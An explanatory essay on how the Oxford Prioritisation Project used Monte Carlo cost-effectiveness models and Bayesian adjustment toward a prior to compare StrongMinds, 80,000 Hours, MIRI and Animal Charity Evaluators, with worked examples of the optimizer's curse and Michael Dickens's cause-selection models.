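# How the Oxford Prioritisation Project compared charities under deep uncertainty

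## The grant to be made and how the shortlist was drawn up

The Oxford Prioritisation Project was a research group of volunteer students at the University of Oxford, active between January and May 2017. Its task was to decide which organisation could do the most good with a grant of £10,000. Tom Sittler was the director and Jacob Lagerros the secretary. The Centre for Effective Altruism provided the money. This charity supports effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and calculation, how to help others the most. The grant went to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

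In *Oxford Prioritisation Project*, a reference entry on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), Pablo classes the group's work as cause prioritisation. This means comparing whole problems, such as global health and the treatment of farm animals, as well as the charities that work on them. Most of what outsiders can learn about how the group operated comes from Lagerros and Sittler's *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* (2017), a long and self-critical account by the two leaders. Only three of seven team members answered the survey that followed the project, so the account largely gives the leaders' view.

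Sittler wanted a real grant partly because a decision with a deadline would force the students to weigh considerations. The two leaders use "considerations" to mean new facts or arguments that should push a view in some direction, other things being equal. People in the movement's debates produced plenty of these, but far fewer worked out how much each existing one should count. Max Dalton, who spent about 15 hours helping the group, had doubts about the focus on weighing. Dalton commented on a draft of the review that weighing mostly helps people choose between two good options, and so tends to change less.

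### The ideas behind the comparison

A gardener wants to grow as many tomatoes as possible and has £10 to spend on seed, the price of one packet. The gardener thinks there is an 80% chance of a good summer, in which the packet yields 50 tomatoes, and a 20% chance of blight, in which it yields none. The *expected value* of the packet is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40 tomatoes, although no actual summer produces 40. Dividing by the price gives a *cost-effectiveness estimate* of 4 tomatoes per pound, which the gardener can compare with other ways of spending the £10. The calculation for charities is the same, with some unit of good done in place of tomatoes.

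Two outcomes describe a summer only crudely. In a *Monte Carlo model*, the gardener would instead give ranges, such as 4 to 12 surviving plants and 0 to 10 tomatoes per plant, with every value in a range equally likely. A computer draws one number from each range, multiplies the two, records the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. The average is still about 40, but the gardener now also has a distribution, in which just over a quarter of the runs give fewer than 20 tomatoes and about one in ten give more than 80.

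Then a stranger at a market stall offers a £10 packet and promises 400 tomatoes. The gardener has bought seed for years, and packets have usually given about 40. That belief, held before hearing about this packet, is the *prior*. A reasonable guess takes both figures into account and lies somewhere between 40 and 400. The less reliable the stranger is, the closer the guess should be to 40.

All this assumes that the gardener can put numbers on the unknowns. If the garden were in a climate where nobody had grown tomatoes, experienced growers might disagree about whether the plants would fruit and what that depends on. This is *deep uncertainty*, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the right probabilities. A donor comparing therapy for depression with research on machines not yet built is in much the same position.

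The Oxford students faced a problem of deep uncertainty. Some analysts respond to such problems by declining to assign probabilities and looking instead for options that do tolerably well in every scenario they can think of. The students assigned probabilities anyway, with wide ranges where they knew little. A wide range is a natural way to express doubt about a number, but it is much less clear that it can express doubt about whether the number belongs in the calculation.

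### Whether £10,000 was a special amount

During the search, the team debated what sort of opportunity to look for. Some members thought that a small donor should look for a purchase that a charity could make with £10,000 but not with £9,000. Sittler, Sietzy and Lagerros called such opportunities lego bricks in *Should the Oxford Prioritisation Project look for lego bricks?* If they are common, finding one matters more than finding the best organisation, because even an excellent charity may do nothing extra with a donation too small to fund its next step.

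Their main reply was that charities can save. A charity with yearly revenue *R* and fixed costs *F* has *D* = *R* − *F* to spend at its discretion, so it needs *L*/*D* years to save for a purchase of size *L*. With £2,000 a year to spare, it would need five years to save £10,000. A gift of £2,000 cuts the wait to four years, and a gift of £6,000 cuts it to two. Each pound brings the purchase forward a little, so the benefit grows gradually with the size of the gift instead of appearing only when the gift is large enough to trigger the purchase.

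This works only if *D* is fairly large and the opportunity remains available in the meantime. Sittler and colleagues guessed that *D* would be at least a tenth of revenue, since a charity with £1 million a year would be reckless to commit £990,000 of it and then depend on every £10,000 donor. Konstantin Sietzy thought that fixed costs could be higher than this suggests. Staff will not happily accept a pay freeze to fund a future purchase, partners in the field leave when work stops, and managers find other uses for savings. Sittler and colleagues did not resolve the disagreement.

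The students could leave it open because a donor who does not know where a charity's steps lie has to average over many possible step functions, and that average is smooth. They had neither the contacts nor the time to learn each charity's finances well enough to locate the steps. They also struggled to think of a single £10,000 item a charity might buy, since a new employee might cost £50,000 a year. So they decided to look for the highest expected cost-effectiveness at the margin, meaning the good that the next pound does, much as they would have with £5,000 or £20,000. This made the later comparison possible, because one figure per charity is enough to rank them only if the exact size of the gift does not matter.

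### The veto and the pledges

Owen Cotton-Barratt could veto the final grant. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, lists him as Director of Research at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was paying for the grant. The veto was there in case the project went badly off course and picked an obviously poor recipient. According to Lagerros and Sittler, he would have been reluctant to use it. The veto therefore gave nobody a reason to look harder among the respectable candidates.

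The leaders had expected the group to argue more honestly and waste less time on subjects its members happened to enjoy, because £10,000 depended on its conclusions. Afterwards they were much less confident of this. The approaching decision did give people a polite way to end unproductive discussions, but members still deferred too readily to those they saw as authorities and still talked about what they already knew.

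Members also pledged their own money to whichever organisation won. Each kept the amount secret, and the pledges ranged from £0 to £200. Lagerros and Sittler could not separate the effect of the pledges from that of the grant, but there is reason to think the pledges had little effect. A pledge cost the member the same whichever organisation won, so nobody lost money by deciding carelessly. One member described a constant "safety net", because the money was almost certain to go to a charity that experts thought well of. This made a bad choice unlikely, but it gave members little incentive to distinguish a good charity from the best one.

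### From an open search to four organisations

The search began with no restriction on cause or type of organisation. The leaders knew this would make it hard, because there were a great many candidates and they worked on problems with no obvious common measure. They chose an open search anyway because they thought an artificial limit would make the work feel like a student exercise, and they expected the ambition to motivate the team. By their own account it did not, and if anything motivation rose after the goals became less ambitious.

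The whole team was meant to draw up the shortlist systematically, using the evidence gathered by a set deadline to choose the organisations with the highest expected impact. This required all nine members to be able to judge the evidence. Sittler and Lagerros had chosen the team from online applications alone, which asked for a CV, an approach to a research question and a rough estimate of the total length of water slides in the United States. They had deliberately admitted some beginners, hoping to train them, and had overestimated what several of the others knew. They then set aside the early weeks for reading and short presentations on the main concepts, but concluded that, with one exception, members were about as able to contribute to this kind of research at the end of the project as at the start.

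The members' choice of topics also caused trouble. The leaders had worried that each member would defend a "pet charity", but members were more attached to areas, and each preferred to keep researching the field they already knew. Those choices rested on conflicting premises, which members were extremely reluctant to reconcile. The leaders suspected that each person was looking for anything better than some private benchmark, and that the benchmarks were far apart. A team in that state can produce nine separate lists of promising charities but has no way to merge them into one.

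Attendance at meetings fell. Some members had health or family problems and others lost interest, and by the end four of the nine had dropped out. From about the halfway point, the leaders put most of their effort into keeping the team from dissolving. They gave up on the joint shortlist and picked four organisations without input from the team, based on their hunches about expected impact and the intellectual value of building a quantitative model of each organisation. Lagerros and Sittler describe the result as a "highly subjective and under-justified judgement call", but say they are satisfied with the decision because it saved most of the value that the project could still produce.

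Two of their choices were 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2016) described itself as a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does basic research on how to design smarter-than-human artificial intelligence so that it serves human interests. The third was StrongMinds, which treats depression in Africa with a simple form of group talk therapy, as its founder Sean Mayberry explained to Kantor (2025) in *We're not in love with the model*. The fourth was initially the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat and other animal products. The team later found its impact too difficult to understand and replaced it with Animal Charity Evaluators, which researches the most effective ways to help animals and recommends charities to donors.

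The Good Food Institute lost its place because the students could not model it, so ease of modelling had in effect become a third criterion. Being hard to model is no evidence that the institute did less good than its replacement. Lack of room for more money does not explain the swap either, since Animal Charity Evaluators thought, in *The Good Food Institute*, that the institute could use at least another $500,000 to $1 million in 2017.

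A ranking can only compare the organisations on the shortlist. Suppose, for illustration, that 256 organisations were worth considering at the start. Cutting them to four takes six halvings, and choosing one of the four takes two more. Counted this way, the project did three quarters of the narrowing by judgement, before the modelling began. The true number of candidates is unknown, but any large number gives a similar share.

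A former member of the team, commenting on the review, recalled that the cost-effectiveness estimates for the four organisations differed by a factor of about a hundred. If the estimates were roughly right, choosing well among the four could still matter a great deal. But such a wide spread also makes the shortlist more worrying, because the two well-informed people who picked the four partly on hunches may have passed over an organisation far better than the winner. More careful modelling of the four would not have revealed this.

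The criterion of intellectual value is hard to defend as a way of finding the best recipient, because what students learn from modelling a charity has no bearing on how much good £10,000 does there. The project's leaders make little attempt to defend it on those grounds. It did suit a group that also wanted to publish instructive reasoning, and the final list spanned mental health, animals, artificial intelligence and career advice. The leaders urge anyone who repeats the exercise to begin modelling on the first day and, less strongly, recommend starting from an existing shortlist. This would save months of searching, but it would leave most of the choice to whoever wrote the shortlist.

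## Building a Monte Carlo model of each charity

The students now needed a single figure for how much good the next pound would do at each of the four organisations. They built their models in the last few weeks of the project. Lagerros and Sittler consider these models the project's main intellectual contribution, but call them "extremely speculative".

### How a Guesstimate model works

Guesstimate is a web spreadsheet whose cells can hold probability distributions as well as single numbers. The modeller first breaks a charity's effect into quantities that multiply together. For an imaginary helpline, these are the number of extra callers it can help with a £1,000 gift and the months of good health each caller gains. The modeller is unsure about both numbers and types "1 to 10" into each cell.

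In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) explains that this notation stands for a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval from 1 to 10. A quantity has a *lognormal distribution* if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which suits quantities that vary by factors of ten. The median here is √(1 × 10), or about 3.2. The average is higher, about 4.0, because a few draws land well above 10.

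A third cell repeatedly takes a random draw from each of the other two and multiplies them, as in the tomato example. The middle result is 10 months of health per £1,000, the average is about 16, and 90% of the results lie between about 2 and 51. That range is narrower than 1 to 100 because two independent draws are rarely both very high or both very low.

In a long chain, a small share of the draws can supply most of the average. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that later built a model covering several causes, used 150,000 draws and warned that very remote possibilities can dominate the results. Even that many draws can be too few. If the model randomly draws whether a one-in-a-million event happens, about 86% of runs of that size will not include the event, and their averages will leave it out. Multiplying the event's effect by its probability, instead of drawing whether it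 happens, avoids this problem.

To rank the charities, the students also needed every chain to end in the same unit. Health researchers often use the *disability-adjusted life-year* (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, so a health charity does good by averting DALYs. The students had to find an equivalent for animals, careers and future generations.

### StrongMinds

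Therapy for depression has the shortest chain of steps: the cost of treating one person, the size and duration of the improvement, and the weight of a year of depression against a year of health. In the Oxford Prioritisation Project's *A model of StrongMinds*, Konstantin Sietzy and a teammate gave severe depression a weight of 0.658, so a year of it counts as losing about two thirds of a healthy year. The model estimated a cost of about $660 per DALY, so fully relieving one person's severe depression for a year costs about $434 (0.658 × $660).

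One reader suspected that this was worse than GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. The discussion stalled on units because GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, reported its results per "life saved equivalent", a phrase whose meaning depended on the values of whichever staff member filled in the spreadsheet. The median staff member counted the death of a child under five as about 8 DALYs, while a reader had supposed that a saved life meant 50 to 100 years of good living. Mosquito nets save lives and therapy mostly improves them, so the value placed on a saved life can by itself change the comparison between them by a factor of six or more.

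Later work suggests that the therapy's effect was the part of the chain that deserved the most attention. GiveWell compared four sets of inputs for StrongMinds. The cost per person ranged from $90 to $170, while the total gain from treating one person ranged from 0.4 to 13.2 points of life satisfaction. StrongMinds came out at between 0.4 and 9.2 times as cost-effective as cash. *Talking through depression* traces a fall in the cost from $170 to $63 per person, partly because StrongMinds spread its overheads over more patients and paused an expensive teletherapy programme. That 2.7-fold fall matters, but it is small compared with the disagreement about how much the therapy helps.

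### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours counts *significant plan changes*, cases in which someone clearly switches from one career option to another because of its work. It scores each change by its likely impact, for example as 1 or 10, and adds up the scores to get a number of "impact-adjusted" changes. The students multiplied the number of these changes that a pound buys by the value of one change. They set that value equal to that of a Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give 10% of one's lifetime income to effective charities.

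By November 2016, 80,000 Hours had spent about £700,000 and recorded just over 1,500 impact-adjusted changes, at a cost of £470 each. The work had also taken 28 person-years. Staff estimated they could otherwise have earned and donated about £18,000 a year each, which adds £504,000. Treating this as a lower bound, they put the full cost at £1.5 million, or £1,000 per change. Giving What We Can valued a pledge at £58,000 of extra donations, after allowing for money people would have given anyway, people who stop giving, and delay.

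80,000 Hours also made a more cautious calculation. Pledges made up only 13% of its impact-adjusted changes in 2016, so counting the pledges alone gives 0.13 × £58,000 = £7,540 per change. The students in effect assumed that the other 87% were worth as much as pledges on average. Together with the treatment of staff time, this choice produces very different returns:

| Value of one change | Return per £1 if a change costs £470 | Return per £1 if a change costs £1,000 |
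|---|---|---|
| Every change worth a full pledge (£58,000) | £123 | £58 |
| Pledges only (£7,540) | £16 | £7.50 |

Even at the lowest figure, 80,000 Hours is a better use of money than a direct gift to the charities that pledgers support. But a comparison with the other three organisations depends on the size of the return, which varies by a factor of 16 even if the £58,000 is correct. CEARCH, another research group, later argued that estimates of a pledge's value need evidence from comparable cases elsewhere, both on how long people keep giving and on how much they would have given anyway. Giving What We Can had estimated the second by asking its own members, and 80,000 Hours doubted that the same percentage applied to people it had persuaded.

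Readers on the EA Forum criticized other inputs. One pointed out that a change with a score of 10 counted as ten pledges, which made it worth over $500,000 in donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. A student could earn that score by planning to "become a major advocate of effective causes", and the reader did not believe that such a plan was worth that much.

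A representative of 80,000 Hours replied that a few outliers could pull up the average. Three of the people behind the 1,500 changes each expected to give away more than $100 million over their lifetimes. If one of them did so entirely because of 80,000 Hours, those donations alone would average about $67,000 per recorded change. The representative added that most people with a score of 10 worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) or on charities that support other charities. These causes were probably at least five times as cost-effective as malaria nets, so giving them $100,000 would do as much good as spending $500,000 on nets.

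The reader answered that a modeller who believes in the outliers should estimate them directly, without translating them into pledges. This seems right. If an average depends on three possible fortunes, the modeller needs to research those three people, and can learn little about them from the value of an ordinary pledge. The fivefold multiplier is also awkward in a model meant to help compare causes, since using it means assuming part of the answer.

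Another commenter had looked at some of the changes with a score of 10 and thought a few were worth less than a single pledge. The students had given a career change the same average and spread as a pledge, although careers vary far more. 80,000 Hours and the student who built the model agreed that the spread should have been wider. How much wider depends on whether the uncertainty is about individual changes or about their average. Suppose that nine changes in ten are worth nothing and the tenth is worth ten pledges. The average is still one pledge, with a standard deviation of three. At £470 each, £10,000 buys about 21 changes, and the standard deviation of their average is 3/√21, or about 0.65 of a pledge. Buying more changes reduces the uncertainty from differences between people, but not from an error in the estimated average.

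### Average and marginal returns

The students divided a year's costs by that year's plan changes. This gave the average cost of a plan change, but a donor needs to know what the next pound will achieve. The student who built the model argued that more money would pay for more experienced and productive staff, so the next pound would achieve more than the average one. A commenter objected that such staff also cost more, and that if 80,000 Hours had an opportunity better than its average, it could already have moved money there from its weaker activities. The student largely conceded the point.

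The cost per plan change had certainly fallen. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* gives £3,500 at the end of 2013, including staff time, and £1,000 three years later, although the later figure counts weighted changes. But a charity can become cheaper to run each year and still have little use for an extra £10,000. By the time of the discussion, 80,000 Hours had reached the upper end of its fundraising targets, and its representative expected diminishing returns on further money. If it did not use the gift to grow faster, it would raise less the following year. The gift would then save money for another donor, perhaps the large foundation Open Philanthropy, and its value would depend on how that donor used the savings. The students' chain left out both this effect and the charity's future growth, which some readers thought could outweigh everything else.

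The gap is easier to see at Animal Charity Evaluators. Its chain starts with the donations it moves to the charities it recommends, followed by how much those charities help animals. Animal Charity Evaluators (2018) reported that it had influenced over $6 million in donations in 2017, more than $9 for every $1 spent on its programmes, for the third year running. Yet Open Philanthropy, in *Animal Charity Evaluators General Support*, thought it fairly likely that its own grant would return roughly one to one in the near term. It gave the money partly to build up the organisation for the longer term. A modeller who used the average return would get a near-term result about nine times as high as one who used this forecast. The chain also needs a rate of exchange between a year of an animal's life and a year of a human's, which donation data cannot supply.

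### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI hoped to work out a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Its leading researchers thought that without major progress on this, advanced AI would very probably cause a catastrophe. The good done by a donation is then the product of three things: how much it raises the chance of solving the research agenda, how much MIRI's success would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and how much future life is at stake. This is a *longtermist estimate*, meaning that most of the value lies in effects on the far future.

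An example with invented figures shows how the parts interact. Suppose the whole agenda costs $100 million and solving it lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that the population stays at eight billion and the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year. Humanity would then last another 1,000 years on average, for a total of eight trillion years of life. With an 18% chance of solving the agenda, which was the students' own average, the result is 0.18 × 0.001 × 8 trillion ÷ $100 million, or about 14 years of life per dollar. If the yearly risk were one in a million instead, humanity would last a million years on average, and the result would be 14,400 years of life per dollar.

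Nobody has evidence that could pin down this risk to within a factor of a thousand. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that the expected number of future beings is vast, so the best ways of helping them do much more good than mosquito nets. A reader of one later model proposed valuing humanity's survival at 10<sup>70</sup> happy lives. When a model includes figures this large, they determine its result.

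Readers of the Oxford model argued mostly about MIRI's chance of success. The students had used a Beta(10, 45) distribution. Its average is 10/(10 + 45), or 18%, its standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, and roughly 95% of draws fall between 9% and 30%. One critic put the chance near one in a million, arguing that the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had taken mathematicians about a century, and that MIRI's problems were probably harder for a small team outside academia. A defender replied that researchers solve the questions they set themselves far more often than one time in a million. That is a good reply to the one-in-a-million estimate but a weaker defence of 18%, since researchers usually choose questions partly because they look solvable.

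Under the students' distribution, the probability that the chance of success is below 1% is about one in six billion. The students had therefore almost ruled out the critic's view, even though the purpose of using a distribution was to express doubt. If they had given equal weight to their own average of 18% and the critic's estimate of almost zero, the average would have been about 9%, and MIRI's expected value would have halved.

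A halving matters much less than how long humanity lasts. In the invented example, the critic's one-in-a-million chance puts the cost of a year of life at $12,500 if humanity lasts 1,000 years, far more than the $660 per DALY for StrongMinds. If humanity lasts a million years, the cost falls to $12.50. The critic's number therefore defeats the case for MIRI only if the future is fairly short.

A solved agenda also helps only if AI developers can use the solution. The person who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety put the chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help developers at about 20%, or about 10% after allowing for other research that might provide the same help anyway. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later came to feel that their past alignment research had failed, according to an account from within the institute. The 2017 model's estimate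 for MIRI had a very wide spread. A reader of *Four quantitative models, aggregation and final decision*, the project's final post, thought this was why MIRI did not win after the team adjusted the estimates.

### Settling the inputs

The team chose the final inputs to the models in a single session of about six hours. Lagerros thought it plausible that this session did as much to guide the decision as the first few weeks of the project. Lagerros and Sittler found that disagreements became more productive when members asked which input they would change. For instance, someone who distrusted the case for MIRI could no longer just call it speculative, and had to say whether they doubted the chance of success or the usefulness of a solution. Less experienced members also made more progress once they were working on explicit models.

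Choosing numbers by discussion is risky in a group as deferential as this one. Sempere asked several people to estimate the value of past grants, and concluded that it might have been better to give them a mostly factual summary and have them form their own judgements before reading anyone else's. The Oxford students could have written down their figures privately before the session. The gaps between those figures would also have given them a rough minimum width for each range.

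### Signs of a bad model

A range is too narrow if informed people hold views well outside it. The modeller can easily check this by asking a critic for a number, and can then mix the critic's view with the original distribution, as in the calculation for MIRI.

A less visible mistake is to treat inputs as independent when they are correlated. A well-run helpline, for example, might both attract more callers and help each of them more. If the two numbers in the helpline example were perfectly correlated, the average would rise from 16 months to 27, and the 90% range would widen to between 1 and 100 months. For 80,000 Hours, assuming independence may instead make the estimate too high, because the career changes that cost least to bring about may also be the least valuable.

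A single input can also account for nearly all the uncertainty in the result. When a modeller multiplies lognormal quantities, each contributes to the spread of the result in proportion to the square of the logarithm of its range. If one input is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 and another by a factor of 2, the wider one accounts for about 99% of the spread on the logarithmic scale, so weeks of research on the narrower one would barely change the result.

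Modellers can find the inputs that most affect a result with a sensitivity test, in which they change one input at a time and record how far the result moves. A reader of the 80,000 Hours model complained that the students had written a long section on its limitations but had not discussed how sensitive the result was to their assumptions. Animal Charity Evaluators ran these tests on its own Guesstimate models of two animal charities. For The Humane League, the result depended most on the figures for corporate outreach. For Animal Equality, the most important input switched between corporate and grassroots outreach, depending on the random numbers Guesstimate drew.

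## Adjusting the estimates toward a prior and ranking the charities

The students now had four distributions, and MIRI's was especially wide. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had argued against simply funding the charity with the highest average in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He thought donors should combine a rough estimate with a prior, because the estimate leaves out what the donor knew before making it, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

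In one of Karnofsky's examples, a passer-by can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. A passer-by who compared only these two estimates would let the child drown.

Review sites face a milder version of the problem. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

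BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for choosing ten extra reviews instead of one or a hundred. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used a larger number, and that lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones when it lowered the number. Choosing a prior for charities is harder still, because nobody knows the average good they do per pound, or whether to group a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities.

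### Why the top estimate is usually too high

The highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. Suppose four charities are equally good, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one power of ten. On average, the highest estimate will be about one power of ten too high, even though no individual estimate is biased upward. With a hundred charities, it will be about two and a half powers of ten too high.

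This is known as the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) connects it to Karnofsky's argument and to an article by Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, on how to beat it. The standard remedy comes from Smith and Winkler, whom Coverage Critic quotes. The analyst states a prior for the true values and describes how accurate the estimates are, then combines both with the estimates and ranks the options by the result. If the prior and the stated accuracy are right, the top-ranked option is no longer overestimated on average. Coverage Critic doubts the remedy, and for charities both inputs are usually guesses.

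### The formula and an example

At GiveWell's request, Dario Amodei worked out the adjustment for a prior and an estimate error that both follow a bell curve. Since charities differ by factors of ten, it makes sense to apply the formula to logarithms:

adjusted mean = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ estimate variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ estimate variance)

adjusted variance = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ estimate variance)

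The variance is the square of the spread (the standard deviation), so a number with a small spread gets much more weight than one with a large spread.

The figures in this example are invented. On its scale, 0 stands for 1 unit of good per pound, 1 for 10 units and 3 for 1,000 units. The prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, so about two thirds of charities do between 0.1 and 10 units of good per pound. Charity A has an estimate of 1 with a spread of 0.5, and Charity B has an estimate of 3 with a spread of 2.

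For A, the adjusted mean is (0 + 1/0.25) ÷ (1 + 1/0.25) = 0.8. For B, it is (0 + 3/4) ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.6. Converting back from logarithms gives medians of 6.3 units (10<sup>0.8</sup>) for A and 4.0 units (10<sup>0.6</sup>) for B. The average of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by about 10<sup>1.15 × variance</sup>. The adjusted variances are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

| | Raw median | Raw mean | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
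|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 10 | 19 | 6.3 | 11 |
| Charity B | 1,000 | 40 million | 4.0 | 33 |

A has the higher median and B has the higher mean, even after the adjustment divided B's mean by more than a million. A donor who wants to do the most good on average should rank by the mean, or expected value, although B has only about a 42% chance of being better than A. Half of B's adjusted mean comes from the 2% of cases in which it does more than about 280 units of good, so ranking by the mean relies on the shape of a tail that hardly anyone can check.

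Because the prior's median is 1 unit, the adjustment raises both the raw median and the raw mean to the power *w*, where *w* is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and estimate variances. For A, *w* is 0.8, and for B it is 0.2. With a single prior, the ranking can change only because some estimates are less reliable than others. If all the estimates had the same spread, they would have the same *w* and stay in the same order.

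Karnofsky also used the formula, on the ordinary scale, to answer a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to do some enormous harm if refused. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stranger's claim has a value of *X* and an error with a standard deviation of *X*. The adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100, so larger threats deserve less attention.

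On the logarithmic scale, this protection is not automatic. If the prior and the estimate have equal spreads, a claim of 10<sup>40</sup> shrinks only to 10<sup>20</sup>. It becomes negligible only if the modeller gives the estimate a much larger spread.

### The final ranking and the grant

The Oxford team adjusted its estimates with a prior and gave the £10,000 to 80,000 Hours. A reader of *Four quantitative models, aggregation and final decision* thought MIRI lost because of both the wide spread of its estimate and the prior. The team strongly doubted that any organisation could do as much good as the MIRI model implied, and such an uncertain estimate did little to reduce that doubt.

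None of the readers who discussed the decision gave the prior's centre or width, explained how the team fitted the Guesstimate outputs, reported the final adjusted figures, or said whether the team ranked by mean or median. Their discussion is therefore not enough to recompute the ranking or to tell whether switching between mean and median would change it.

The former team member who recalled a hundredfold gap between the four estimates did not specify whether this was before or after the adjustment. If it was before, and the estimates were about as uncertain as the prior, the adjustment would have reduced the gap to tenfold. If it was after, the raw estimates were much further apart.

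The student who modelled 80,000 Hours gave another reason to expect it to beat MIRI, but admitted that the reasoning was loose. Some of the people 80,000 Hours advises go into fairly low-risk work such as global health. The aggregation seemed to favour such work, probably because of the prior, and to penalise the high-risk, high-return work that MIRI focuses on.

The student had also agreed that the model gave career changes too narrow a spread, which favoured the winner, 80,000 Hours. Suppose its raw median was 100 units, and the prior was the one in the example. With a spread of 0.5, its adjusted median would be 40 and its adjusted mean 68. With a spread of 1, they would be 10 and 38. A wider spread would therefore have lowered both its median and its mean, though perhaps not by enough to change the result.

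### Counting the prior twice

The formula treats an estimate as a measurement of a true value, and the spread as how far such measurements tend to fall from that value. A Guesstimate output is instead a statement of belief, because the students entered ranges that expressed what they believed. If they had already considered how rarely charities achieve extraordinary results, the output contains the prior, and adjusting it counts the prior twice.

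In the example, adjusting both charities a second time by mistake reduces A's mean to 7.2 and B's to 7.0, which reverses their ranking by mean. The second adjustment has the same effect as halving the variance of the prior, so it always penalizes the less certain option more.

The adjustment is appropriate if the modellers thought only about the separate steps and never asked whether the combined estimate was believable. This was probably only partly true of the Oxford modellers. Their 18% chance of success for MIRI's research agenda presumably reflects some general sense of how often research succeeds. But people who choose inputs one at a time can easily reach a combined estimate that none of them would have believed at the start.

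Michael Dickens, a donor who built a similar model the year before, made this mistake and corrected it. He explains in *On Priors* (Dickens, 2016) that he first widened his ranges because cost-effectiveness estimates are often wrong, then realised that the prior already allowed for this. For work on existential risk, he cut the spread from 4 powers of ten to 2. Under the prior he eventually chose, this change alone raises the adjusted value of that work from about 4 to about 225 times that of GiveDirectly.

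### Who sets the width of the prior

In the example, the width of the prior matters as much as the choice between mean and median:

| Spread of the prior | A's median | B's median | A's mean | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 11 | 33 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 32 | 16 | 6,300 |

By either summary, a sceptic with a spread of 0.5 prefers A and an enthusiast with a spread of 2 prefers B, so they could fund different charities even if they agreed about everything in the two models.

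*Expected value estimates you can take somewhat literally* proposes that evaluators shrink their estimates according to how closely their past estimates matched the actual values, but few evaluators ever learn those values. Dickens looked at published cost-effectiveness figures for global health programmes and decided that they could not settle how much to shrink the estimates. There were too few figures, they covered only health, and researchers had selected the programmes because they already seemed worth studying.

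Dickens instead worked backwards from a comparison about which he had a clear opinion. GiveWell's estimate made the Against Malaria Foundation 11 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. Because the evidence for GiveDirectly was stronger, Dickens was indifferent between giving $1 to the foundation and giving $6 to $8 to GiveDirectly. He then looked for a prior that gave a similar answer. With GiveDirectly as the median, three widths produced these adjusted values:

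| | Raw estimate | Spread of the estimate | Prior spread 0.5 | Prior spread 1 | Prior spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveDirectly | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 11 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 10 |
| Animal advocacy | 20,000 | 0.8 | 16 | 420 | 2,200 |
| Existential risk work | 10<sup>40</sup> | 2 | 225 | 100 million | 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

Dickens chose a prior spread of 0.5. The method is reasonable for charities that resemble the Against Malaria Foundation, but it is of little use for existential risk, because nobody's intuitions about malaria nets are precise enough to support a conclusion about it. By the same formula, a donor who thinks $1 to the foundation is worth $6 to GiveDirectly gets a prior spread of 0.52, and one who thinks it is worth $8 gets 0.77. The adjusted value of existential risk work is then about 310 for the first donor and 130,000 for the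 second.

*A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2016) applied this prior to a larger set of causes and ranked them by adjusted mean. The raw estimate for AI safety research was about 100 times that for animal advocacy. After the adjustment, animal advocacy ranked higher, at 20,000 times the direct effects of GiveDirectly compared with 10,000 times for AI safety, because the AI safety estimate was much less certain. The order changed only when Dickens widened the prior to 3 powers of ten, which Dickens thought was far too wide.

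Those figures also depended on where Dickens centred the prior. He gave animal advocacy a prior median of 10 and effects on the far future a median of 100, because he reasoned that animals and future beings should be easier to help if powerful people neglect them. When he set every median to 1, the results kept the same order but fell to 240 and 119. The higher medians had made the results more than 80 times larger.

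A prior also does little to catch ordinary mistakes. Dickens first found that spreading good values among AI researchers was about ten times better than AI safety research. He later discovered an arithmetic error that had changed the raw estimate by several orders of magnitude. After he corrected it, spreading good values came out slightly worse than AI safety research.

### When good news lowers a score

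In *Where I Am Donating in 2016*, Dickens (2016) planned to give $20,000 to the Good Food Institute, which the Oxford team later dropped because it was too hard to model. A commenter who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and previously at MIRI, tested the model behind Dickens's decision.

One input was how many people would take up cultured meat once they could buy it, with an 80% range from 500 million to 2 billion. When the commenter raised the upper end to 6 billion, the institute's score for direct effects fell from 9,375 to 1,855, even though it is good for the institute if more people might switch. Also lowering the bottom of the range to 100 million reduced the score to 138.

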